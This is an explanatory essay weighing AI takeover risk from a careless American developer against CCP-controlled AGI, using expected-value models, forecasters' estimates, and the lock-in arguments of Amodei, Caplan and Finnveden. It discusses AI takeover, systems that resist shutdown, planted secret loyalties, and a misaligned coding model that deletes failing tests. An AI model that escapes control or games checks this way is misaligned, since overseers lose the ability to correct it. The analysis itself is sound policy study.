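# A Careless American AI Developer or a Chinese AGI Project: Comparing the Risks

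## What exactly is being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China, and several of those companies' leaders talk openly about reaching AGI. People who worry about AGI disagree over whether it would be worse for it to come from a careless American company or from a project that answers to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China and has authority over its companies.

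The view that America must develop AGI first has powerful backers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes this view, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Tomás B. complained that people like Altman and Amodei seem to treat the preference for American AGI as an axiom. Tomás B., a citizen of neither America nor China, asked whether anyone had written a justification.

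### The terms

AGI differs from other AI in its breadth. A chess program can beat every human at chess but do nothing else, whereas an AGI could keep a firm's accounts and debug its software, each as well as a professional would. Some definitions are slightly less demanding. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), for example, describes AGI as matching people on most cognitive tasks.

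Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field, such as one that could solve in a week problems that a physics department had worked on for decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it about a year after AGI, because AGI systems would speed up AI research; *Summary of Situational Awareness* sets out his reasoning. The word has recently taken on other meanings in the United States. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so its "SI models" are present-day ones. A bill now before Congress defines the word by a list of abilities, including continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. In arguments about who should build superintelligence first, the word nearly always has the older meaning.

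An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people directing it intend. When told to make a failing test pass, an aligned coding system fixes the program, while a misaligned one may just delete the test. Alignment in this sense doesn't depend on whether the intentions are good, so a system that picks dissidents out of a nation's phone records because a ministry told it to is aligned with the ministry.

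In an AI takeover, AI systems escape human control and hold decisive power themselves. For example, copies of a system could run a country's power grid and weapons, with nobody able to switch them off.

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to dominate all rivals. A state would have one, for example, if its AI could disable every other country's nuclear missiles before launch. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give this advantage to whoever has it first. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions that, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate what the leader builds. It adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

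Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, so stable that nobody can change it. Many dictatorships have ended because soldiers refused an order. A dictatorship whose soldiers and police were obedient machines might never end that way. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of lock-in from China. He thinks that if it reached superintelligence first, the result could be a "stable totalitarian world regime".

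### Two dangers and four cases

The debate often merges two dangers that have little in common. One is an AI that nobody controls, and the other is an AI that obeys people who use it to do harm. Jackson Wagner, commenting on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, separated them by asking first whether a nation's AI companies seem likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and then what the nation's leaders would do with one. He put the questions in that order because the second only arises if the answer to the first is yes.

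Progress on alignment therefore reduces one danger but makes the other possible. Another commenter on Tomás B.'s post, sanyer, thinks a controllable superintelligence would most likely be "narrowly aligned", meaning aligned to its creators or to whoever controls it at the time, not to a whole country, let alone humanity.

Two dangers and two countries give four cases.

| | American project | Chinese project |
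|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the AI | A careless company builds a system it cannot stop | A Chinese developer makes the same mistake |
| The AI obeys | Company heads or a government use it to escape the limits on their power | The CCP uses it to make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps abroad |

People who ask whether the careless American company is the smaller danger are usually comparing two of these, the American project that loses control and the Chinese project that keeps it. "Careless" here means that a company tests its models less, secures them less or releases them sooner than its most careful peers do.

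The two scenarios are hard to compare because they differ in both the country and the danger. Someone who says "better the Americans" may believe that an obedient AI controlled by the CCP would be worse than an AI takeover, or may hold the much milder view that the American company, careless or not, will probably keep control of its AI. These claims need different evidence, but they sound alike in conversation.

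A Chinese project could also lose control of its AI. In April 2025, Wagner had the impression that China's developers were trying to match the West on capabilities without thinking much about where the technology might go. People could also misuse an American AGI. In sanyer's view, whichever group controlled a superintelligence inside a democracy would gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the country, and democratic checks and balances would not survive.

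How much the other two cases matter depends on how likely each project is to lose control. If the two were equally likely to, the danger of takeover would be the same on both sides, and the comparison would depend only on who would make better use of an obedient system. If nobody can align a superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds it, as the commenter JenniferRM pointed out in the same discussion. The usual pairing is fair only if the American company is much more likely to lose control than the Chinese project, and that is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

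One case can also lead to another. Poor security is a form of carelessness, and thieves who copied an American company's model weights (its trained parameters) could take its AGI to China. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks American safety efforts would then be mostly irrelevant. One bad outcome of American carelessness is therefore the case in the bottom right corner of the table.

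### How the developers stand to the state

America's frontier developers, which build today's most capable AI models, are private companies, and the federal government regulates them lightly. The only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI was Executive Order 14110, which required companies training large models to share their safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked it before *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) appeared. That paper notes that the state's absence is unusual for such a strategically important technology, since governments were much more involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration.

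As of late 2026, there are many proposals for a federal statute on frontier safety, but none has become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reviews the bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of them want to legislate. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must get past the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

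Individual states have moved ahead with their own rules. The administration has spent a year trying to override them through an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). "Lightly regulated" is the right description for now, but it may not last. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* examines a scenario in which the US government pulls AGI development into a single project under its direct control. In that scenario, the careless American developer might be a government programme rather than a company.

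China's leading developers are also companies, but they differ from American ones in how much control the state can exert over them. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba, each with its own models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published draft rules that would require companies to obtain a licence to export the core technology of any large model that passes one of three thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the draft became law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export-control list. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had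 completed the procedure and received permission to deploy models abroad, according to a state-media affiliate cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

The Chinese authorities had already shown that moving abroad does not put a company beyond their reach. Manus, a startup with Chinese roots that makes AI agents, had relocated to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta, but Beijing had the deal reversed. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that the ministry says the new rules will help keep AI "under human control", while the security minister, Chen Yixin, has centred his own warnings on political security.

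The evidence from 2026 suggests that the Chinese state has ample authority over AI companies but does not yet have a single AGI programme. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) accepts that Beijing has the legal means to compel its firms, but describes an industry that looks very little like a coordinated project. ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99 percent in 2024, and its competitors followed within days. Companies poach each other's researchers. More than thirty provincial governments back rival companies, and Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions, rather than national security, as the reason for its investments.

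The distribution of computing power fits Lin's account. VOA reports that Chinese developers are short of chips and are dealing with the shortage separately. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres with Nvidia hardware, while Zhipu and DeepSeek work with Huawei on domestic processors. A government with one overriding AGI project would presumably have pooled the chips by now. This is an inference, and a secret programme could exist as well, but it would have to get its chips and researchers from the same tight supply.

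Some analysts think such accounts understate the state's ambition. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning, and points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise holds that China has not de-emphasised its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. Both may well be right, but neither shows that China has a single AGI programme. CSET itself reports that the state is funding several routes at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through contact with the physical world. The Wire China saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, and ChinaTalk's *How China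 Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese interest in AGI as a bottom-up movement that is gradually gaining influence among top policymakers.

This could change faster in China than in America. On a visit to a technology park in February 2026, President Xi Jinping told entrepreneurs and officials that the country should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, which cites the New York Times. For now, "a Chinese AGI project" means a company in a fiercely competitive domestic market that the Party could take control of whenever it chose. Until then, managers under commercial pressure would decide how much to test a model and when to release it, much as they do in California.

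### A choice between dates

Erich Grunewald questioned the premise in the comment that Tomás B.'s readers voted to the top. He wrote that people very rarely get to choose between "AGI in the US" and "AGI in China". A more accurate model, which he called "still flawed", is a choice between AGI in America alone and AGI in both countries. An even more accurate one may be a choice between China reaching AGI 6 to 12 months after America and reaching it 3 to 6 months after.

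Recent policy seems to delay Chinese models rather than prevent them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next flagship model had been due that month and was already running late. A source told Reuters, in a report cited by VOA, that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu still expects to build the model.

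How much a few months' lead matters depends on whether it could give a country a lasting advantage. Suppose that getting from AGI to superintelligence takes one year, as Aschenbrenner guesses, and that both countries move at the same pace. If China is nine months behind, it will have had AGI for three months when America reaches superintelligence, and will need another nine to reach it too. If China is four months behind, it will have had AGI for eight months and will need only four more. This difference matters a great deal to someone who thinks that nine months alone with a superintelligence would yield a decisive strategic advantage but four would not. It matters much less to someone who agrees with Asia Society that rivals will keep catching up, especially if the gap between the two countries' best models is already down to the two to three months that Asia Society estimates.

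Grunewald's version also means that the two columns of the table are mostly not alternatives. If both countries build AGI within a year of each other, the world runs the risk of losing control of either system, and has to live with whatever the people in charge of each one do with it if it obeys. In each of his examples the Americans build AGI first, so what the Chinese project can do depends heavily on whether anyone still controls the American system.

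## How can the two dangers be weighed on one scale?

Someone who would rather see the careless American company build AGI accepts a higher chance of AI takeover in exchange for a better future if no takeover happens. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let pA be the chance of takeover if the American project gets there first, and pC the chance if the Chinese project does. Let vA and vC be the value of the future in each case if people keep control. On this scale, a takeover has a value of 0, a good future has a value of 1, and a future worse than a takeover has a value below 0.

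The expected value of a project is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Since a takeover is worth 0, only the cases where people keep control add anything. The American project is therefore preferable when

(1 − pA) × vA > (1 − pC) × vC

### Choosing between the two projects

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American company is the more careless of the two, so pA is 0.30 and pC is 0.20, and that an American future would be as good as anyone could hope, so vA is 1. The American project then scores 0.70 and the Chinese one 0.80 × vC, which makes them equal when vC is 0.875. Anyone who puts vC below 0.875 should prefer the American company despite its carelessness. Most critics of the CCP would put it well below that.

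If AGI is much harder to control, pA might be 0.90 and pC 0.50 (these numbers are also invented). The American project then scores 0.10 and the Chinese one 0.50 × vC, so the break-even value of vC drops to 0.20. Someone who gives a CCP-run future a dismal rating of 0.3 should now want the Chinese project to win.

The break-even moved so far because it depends on the ratio between the two chances of keeping control. In the first example those chances are 0.70 and 0.80, which are nearly equal. In the second they are 0.10 and 0.50, so the Chinese project is five times as likely to keep control. A few points of extra risk matter much more when the risk is already high than when it is low. Raising the risk from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the chance of keeping control from 0.10 to 0.01.

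Setting vA at 1 is also generous to the American side. If a handful of people would probably end up in charge of an American AGI, vA might be only 0.6, and the two break-even values would fall to 0.525 and 0.12.

### Choosing whether to race

The US government can speed up or slow down its own developers, though no government can choose who wins the race to AGI. Changing the developers' pace changes both their odds of winning and the risk they run.

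Suppose America has a 0.85 chance of being first if it doesn't race and a 0.95 chance if it does. Racing also raises pA from 0.20 to 0.30, because the companies test less. pC stays at 0.30 and vA at 1 either way. These numbers are invented too. The expected value of each policy is the chance that America is first times the value of the American project, plus the chance that China is first times the value of the Chinese one.

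| | If vC is 0.4 | If vC is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| America doesn't race | 0.722 | 0.6275 |
| America races | 0.679 | 0.6475 |

The better policy flips from holding back to racing when vC falls below about −0.21.

In the column where vC is 0.4, an American win without a race is worth 0.80 and a Chinese win only 0.28, so a person with these beliefs strongly prefers that America be first. Racing is still a mistake, because it changes the winner in 10 cases out of 100 but adds danger in all 95 of the cases that America wins. Even if a CCP-run future were exactly as bad as a takeover, holding back would be slightly better, by 0.68 to 0.665. Many arguments for racing establish only that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one, which isn't enough to justify racing with these numbers.

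If racing raised pA only to 0.25, the break-even would be about 0.46, and racing would be right for the same person who rates a CCP-run future at 0.4. Two people can therefore agree about the CCP and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks racing reduces safety more than the other does.

### Worse than extinction?

Some people think a CCP-run future would be worse than extinction. If a takeover means extinction, they are setting vC below 0, and any American project with some chance of success scores higher than any Chinese one. At a vC of −0.5, an American company with a 99 percent chance of losing control scores 0.01, while a perfectly safe Chinese project scores −0.5.

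On this view, a Chinese loss of control would be an improvement, since it replaces −0.5 with 0. Anyone who believes this should want Chinese developers to be bad at alignment and should object to Americans sharing safety research with them. Someone who finds that absurd probably doesn't really put vC below 0.

The AI takeover at 0 need not mean extinction, though, and might be less terrible than it sounds. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, partly because humans fall so far short of those standards. If so, a dictator with an obedient AGI could be worse than a disobedient AGI. This argument applies to anyone who seizes power, so vA could fall below 0 as well as vC.

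The conclusion is far from settled. One LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on the site had already considered the question and decided that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The discussion also raises a statistical problem. Nobody knows much about what an AGI's values will be, so the range of possibilities is much wider than for a human. Seizing power is evidence about an AI's values, and the wider the initial range, the more that evidence should lower one's opinion of them. Even if AI systems were nicer than people on average, the ones that take over could still be worse.

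### If nobody can control it

Another group, which includes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks takeover is nearly certain whoever builds the AI. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes Soares as saying that pushing on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods won't work, and that people who use AI systems to help with alignment will probably converge on wrong answers.

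If pA and pC are both 0.99, the American project is ahead by only 0.01, even if the American future would be perfect and the Chinese one worthless. Almost everything then depends on whether anyone builds AGI at all, which is why Soares favours an international shutdown rather than trying to pick a winner.

The argument works only if the risk is about equally high on both sides. If pA were 0.99 and pC 0.90, both projects would probably end in disaster, but the Chinese one would be ten times as likely to avoid it.

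It also matters how sure the pessimist is. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that alignment is hopeless with present methods and a 20 percent chance that it is manageable. If it is hopeless, both projects score 0, so the choice between America and China depends entirely on the 20 percent case. A pessimist can still have good reasons to prefer one builder, but can't reasonably treat that preference as more important than stopping, because stopping is the only thing that helps in the 80 percent case.

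### If tyranny can end

Extinction is permanent, whereas tyrannies have usually ended. People who care mostly about the very long run therefore sometimes conclude that extinction is far worse.

In the model, this belief raises vC. Suppose a CCP-run future would be worth 0.1 if it lasted forever, but there is an even chance that the regime falls early enough for the rest of history to be good, which is worth 1. Then vC is 0.55, the average of the two. If pA is 0.30 and pC is 0.20, the American project still has the higher expected value, at 0.70 compared with 0.44. If pA is 0.90 and pC is 0.50, the Chinese project has the higher expected value, at 0.275 compared with 0.10.

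The chance of a later recovery depends on how durable the regime is. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has about a 63 percent chance of falling within a century. People who fear lock-in think AGI could reduce that yearly chance to roughly zero. If they are right, the even chance of recovery in this example disappears and vC drops back to 0.1.

### Putting in real estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has guessed at pA for something close to the best case. If Anthropic were the leading company and had three months to spend on building powerful AI more carefully, he thinks the chance of takeover would be around 20 percent. He thinks a well-used lead of two or three years would make it substantially lower, though he doesn't expect anyone to have that long. His overall estimate is around 40 percent. He doubts that current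 methods would work on systems vastly more capable than people, and he thinks such systems could arrive quickly once AI automates AI research.

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) vary greatly with the amount of effort put into safety, from 7 percent if strong international cooperation allowed ten years for safety work to 75 percent if developers made almost no effort. How a company uses its time also matters. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that a company with a modest lead should probably accept some risk of losing control early to save time for making the eventual handoff to AI systems safe.

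The most detailed recent figures accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. Eli Lifland, one of its contributors, estimated what would follow if the United States adopted each of several policies in early 2029. The table gives his figures as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), with the chances of avoiding takeover converted to chances of takeover.

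| American policy | Takeover | A great future |
|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown agreed with China | 28% | 42% |
| Sabotage China's programme and spend the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | 55% | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 75% | 10% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and his collaborators' numbers are quite different. If the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, Greenblatt, who also worked on *AI 2040*, estimates the chance of takeover at about 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, estimates roughly 70 percent. If America races, Greenblatt's estimate is 45 percent and Kokotajlo's is 90 percent.

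Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree widely about how dangerous AGI is, but they give similar estimates of how much danger racing adds. Greenblatt's estimate is 25 points and Kokotajlo's is 20, both at least double the ten points in the invented example. Their estimates for the race come from a looser set of assumptions, so these increases are approximate.

The next table puts such figures into the racing model. "Slowing" here means that the leading company spends part of its lead on safety. The takeover risks come from the forecasters. The other inputs are invented: America has a 0.95 chance of being first if it races, the Chinese project is as risky as a racing American one, and vA is 1. Racing is the better policy only if vC is below the number shown.

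| | Takeover risk, slowing and racing | Break-even vC if slowing leaves America a 0.85 chance of being first | Break-even vC if it leaves America a 0.50 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 20%, 45% | −2.9 | 0.49 |
| Lifland | 60%, 75% | −4.1 | 0.33 |
| Kokotajlo | 70%, 90% | −16 | −1.2 |

If slowing down lowers America's chance of winning by only ten percentage points, racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a CCP-run future would be several times as bad as a good future is good. If it lowers that chance by 45 points, racing makes sense on Greenblatt's and Lifland's figures even if a CCP-run future would be only mediocre, but not on Kokotajlo's. The size of the reduction therefore matters at least as much as anyone's opinion of the CCP.

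This use of the estimates is rough because they describe the whole world's chances under an American policy, whereas pA in the model applies to a single project. *AI 2040* itself recommends the verified slowdown, and Hamamoto reports that its contributors call the race "atrocious".

### How much are these estimates worth?

A single estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is not worth much on its own. No AI has ever taken over, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from or be tested against. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo know the same research, worked on the same document and discussed the same scenario, but their estimates still differ by 50 percentage points.

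People outside the AI safety community tend to give lower estimates. EA Crux Project's *Misaligned Catastrophe*, a secondary source to be read with some caution, lists an estimate of 0.3 to 1 percent from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It also gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent among experts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk at about 0 percent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Most of these figures date from 2023 or 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then.

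The figures also don't all measure the same thing. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* warns that such estimates differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. In an interview with Rodriguez, for example, Kokotajlo gave roughly 25 to 30 percent odds to a better future than the takeover he expects by default, yet he gives only a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover if America races. The two estimates are compatible because only the second assumes a race.

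Still, the conclusion depends largely on which estimate of pA one accepts. Suppose the superforecasters are about right, and racing raises pA from 0.01 to 0.02, with pC also at 0.02. If the odds of winning are still 0.85 without racing and 0.95 with it, racing is better unless a CCP-run future would be at least 91 percent as good as an American one. Two people who disagree about whether to race may both be reasoning well from different values of pA.

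None of these forecasts includes a figure for a Chinese project, so pC is even more of a guess. Amodei thinks it is higher than pA. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that projects associated with the CCP will run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. If he is right, most people who ask the question face no trade-off, because the American project is safer and would also lead to a future they consider better. Bauschard objects that Amodei's wider case against a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Testing the claim about safety requires comparing what developers in the two countries actually do.

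### What the model leaves out

The model allows only one winner, so it doesn't cover Grunewald's case, in which both countries build AGI. In the first example, pA was 0.30 and pC was 0.20. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − (0.70 × 0.80), or 0.44. If the Chinese project ended in a takeover only in circumstances where the American one did too, the chance would be 0.30. The actual chance is probably between the two, since the two countries' developers use similar methods and would run into many of the same problems.

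There may not be a single race to win, either. Bauschard notes that America might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and that a company could lead in September and trail in October. To him, a lead matters if it lets one side do something to the other that the other can't counter. A model in which only being first matters exaggerates the value of racing if the lead turns out to be narrow or short.

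This comparison leaves out war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Even a small risk of such a war can change the answer. In the example where vC is −0.5, racing was ahead by 0.6475 to 0.6275. It would lose that lead if it added slightly more than a 3 percent chance of a war as bad as a takeover.

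The model also lets each quantity vary alone, though the quantities affect one another. An American race could make Chinese developers hurry too, which would raise pC along with pA. Racing could also make the future worse even if people keep control. On Lifland's figures, and assuming that a takeover never leads to a great future, about 58 percent of the outcomes without a takeover are great after a verified slowdown, compared with 40 percent after a race. According to Hamamoto, one reason *AI 2040* gives for this difference is that a company head or a president would be tempted to use the AI to become a dictator. If racing lowered vA from 1 to 0.9 in the example where vC is −0.5, racing's expected value would fall from 0.6475 to 0.581, and holding back would again be the better policy.

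## Why might an obedient AGI under the CCP be worse than a careless American one?

People who would rather take their chances with a careless American company usually believe that a CCP-run future would be very bad, and perhaps permanent. Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* in 2024, warning that liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first. Two later works explain in more detail how that might happen. One is by Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. The other is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper from his company that imagines two outcomes of the rivalry with China. Put together, the argument has five steps:

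1. Repressive governments need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse.
2. AI could do those people's work.
3. A government that no longer needed people's cooperation could rule indefinitely.
4. If it were far enough ahead in AI, it could extend its power over other countries.
5. A careless American company might lose control of its AI, but if it didn't, the future could still be free.

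Neither Amodei nor Anthropic defends carelessness. Someone who fears the CCP has to add the last step to conclude that a careless American company is preferable.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. In its paper, it asks the US government to tighten export controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. Each of these measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors or help American companies sell more. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to the $200 million contract it had with the Pentagon. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei also lists AI companies among the possible tyrants. Readers can check his reasoning themselves, but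 they need independent support for Anthropic's factual claims about China.

### Enforcers who refuse

Amodei thinks today's autocracies can only be as cruel as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be. In August 1991, for example, Communist hardliners seized power in Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building.

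Repression also takes a lot of people. If one officer could follow the conversations of a hundred citizens, watching all 1.4 billion people in China would take 14 million officers, plus more people to monitor those officers.

But the worst regimes rarely ran out of willing helpers. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and that both ruled until they died. He thinks totalitarianism ended in their countries because later leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming.

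Iran is a more recent example. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the Iranian government survived a huge uprising in January 2026 by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. The government may not have fully trusted its own troops, since it brought in foreigners, but it still found people to shoot its citizens. The need for human enforcers does limit repression, but less than Amodei suggests.

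### Machines in their place

Amodei describes four tools that could make human enforcers unnecessary. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could break into any computer, read everyone's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI companion that someone had used for years could steer that person's opinions. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler on how to use the other three.

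None of these exists yet in the form he describes. The clearest forerunner is in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the state has repressed the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Anthropic reports that security agencies there used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to carry out repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. Anthropic isn't neutral, but journalists and human rights groups have documented this surveillance for years. The technology helped enforcers do more but didn't replace them. Police still had to arrest the people whom software flagged as suspicious, and guards still had to keep them locked up.

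Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can't give a dictator reliable control, because any system that predicts who is dangerous makes mistakes. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime, and a system judges people correctly 99 percent of the time. In a city of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 real threats but also flags about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is a threat. Across China, it would wrongly flag about 14 million. The police turn loyal citizens against the government if they act on every alert, but they miss more of its real opponents if they set a higher threshold.

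Citizens also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so the system's training data goes out of date. Local officials distort the data further by reporting whatever makes them look competent.

China's pandemic controls show how this can go wrong. A green, yellow or red health code determined whether someone could travel or even leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, angry people across the country demonstrated against the controls, and on 7 December Beijing announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

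Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". This objection is strong against today's systems but much weaker against AGI. A regime doesn't need perfection, and the result depends on the error rate. An AGI could investigate each of the 10,000 or so flagged people as thoroughly as a good detective would. If this second check were also 99 percent accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 100 innocent people and 98 real opponents would still be flagged. Human reviewers are too slow to do this for a whole country, but an AGI could run as many reviewers as it had chips for. There would also be fewer officials to fake the numbers, and a government whose police were drones would have less to fear from public anger.

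A ruler with machine enforcers would still depend on the people who build and maintain them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. For example, an engineer could train a drone army to obey him on a chosen day. The Party would have reason to worry about this too. Replacing China's two million soldiers with machines would greatly reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, but some would remain at first.

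### How a regime could become permanent

Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes face a dilemma. To last, they need successors who believe in the system. If members of the elite can see richer and freer countries, some will stop believing. If the regime shuts the world out, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, its economy stagnates, and eventually its neighbours will be strong enough to remove it. The dilemma would disappear if no free countries were left.

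Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer, because cameras do little to expose the secret sceptics inside the party who might one day lead it. He was more worried about brain scans that could find them, and about life extension, which would make succession unnecessary. The surveillance Amodei describes might find the sceptics without brain scans, since it would infer opinions people have never expressed.

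*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a more detailed account of how AGI could make a regime permanent, including why governments have been unstable in the past and why those causes might stop mattering.

| What has changed or ended regimes | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | No foreign power is strong enough to intervene |
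| Leaders' ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
| Technology that spreads new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | The regime is so far ahead that no invention lets a rival overtake it |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or stand aside for one | Aligned AI systems replace the soldiers |

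To last, a regime would first need a record of what its founders wanted, detailed enough to settle questions they never considered. A written constitution can't do this, but an AI system that had spent years learning the founders' views might. The regime could keep copies in many places to guard against damage. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote would go wrong about once in 3,400 times with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five.

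The AI systems running the country would also have to keep the same goals, but learning about the world might change those goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting the systems to a state that has passed tests. For an important decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask what it would do. Xi Jinping, who is 73, would then not need an heir who shared his views.

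Finally, the regime would have to prevent anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. With enough loyal AI systems, it could cheaply watch for weapons programmes and rival AI projects.

Finnveden and colleagues think a regime like this could last for at least millions of years, but they say little about how likely that is. Their argument assumes that people have solved a simple version of the alignment problem. They think this would be easier than aligning a superintelligence in a race, because human-level AI would be enough and a regime with no rivals could take as long as it needed.

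Having no rivals is the hardest condition to meet. Finnveden and colleagues assume a regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A China with AGI wouldn't have that dominance if America had AGI too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise ties the most durable form of lock-in to a global government with no rival states.

Amodei thinks repression could become permanent even without world domination. The world might split into several autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each with its own AI and a population that has none. Caplan also considers Orwell's world stable, but because all of its countries are miserable, so nobody in the elite sees a better life. The example applies less well if America or Europe stays free, since Chinese officials could still compare their own system with a freer one.

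That comparison may not threaten today's China very much. Caplan says the country moved from totalitarian to merely authoritarian rule after Mao, and he thinks authoritarian governments face a much milder version of the dilemma because many of their citizens live reasonably well. The Party might therefore rule for a long time without AGI. But it has also changed while in power. It once collectivized farms, and within a few decades it was letting people become billionaires. Even permanent Party rule could leave room for improvement unless the leaders also chose to lock in their values.

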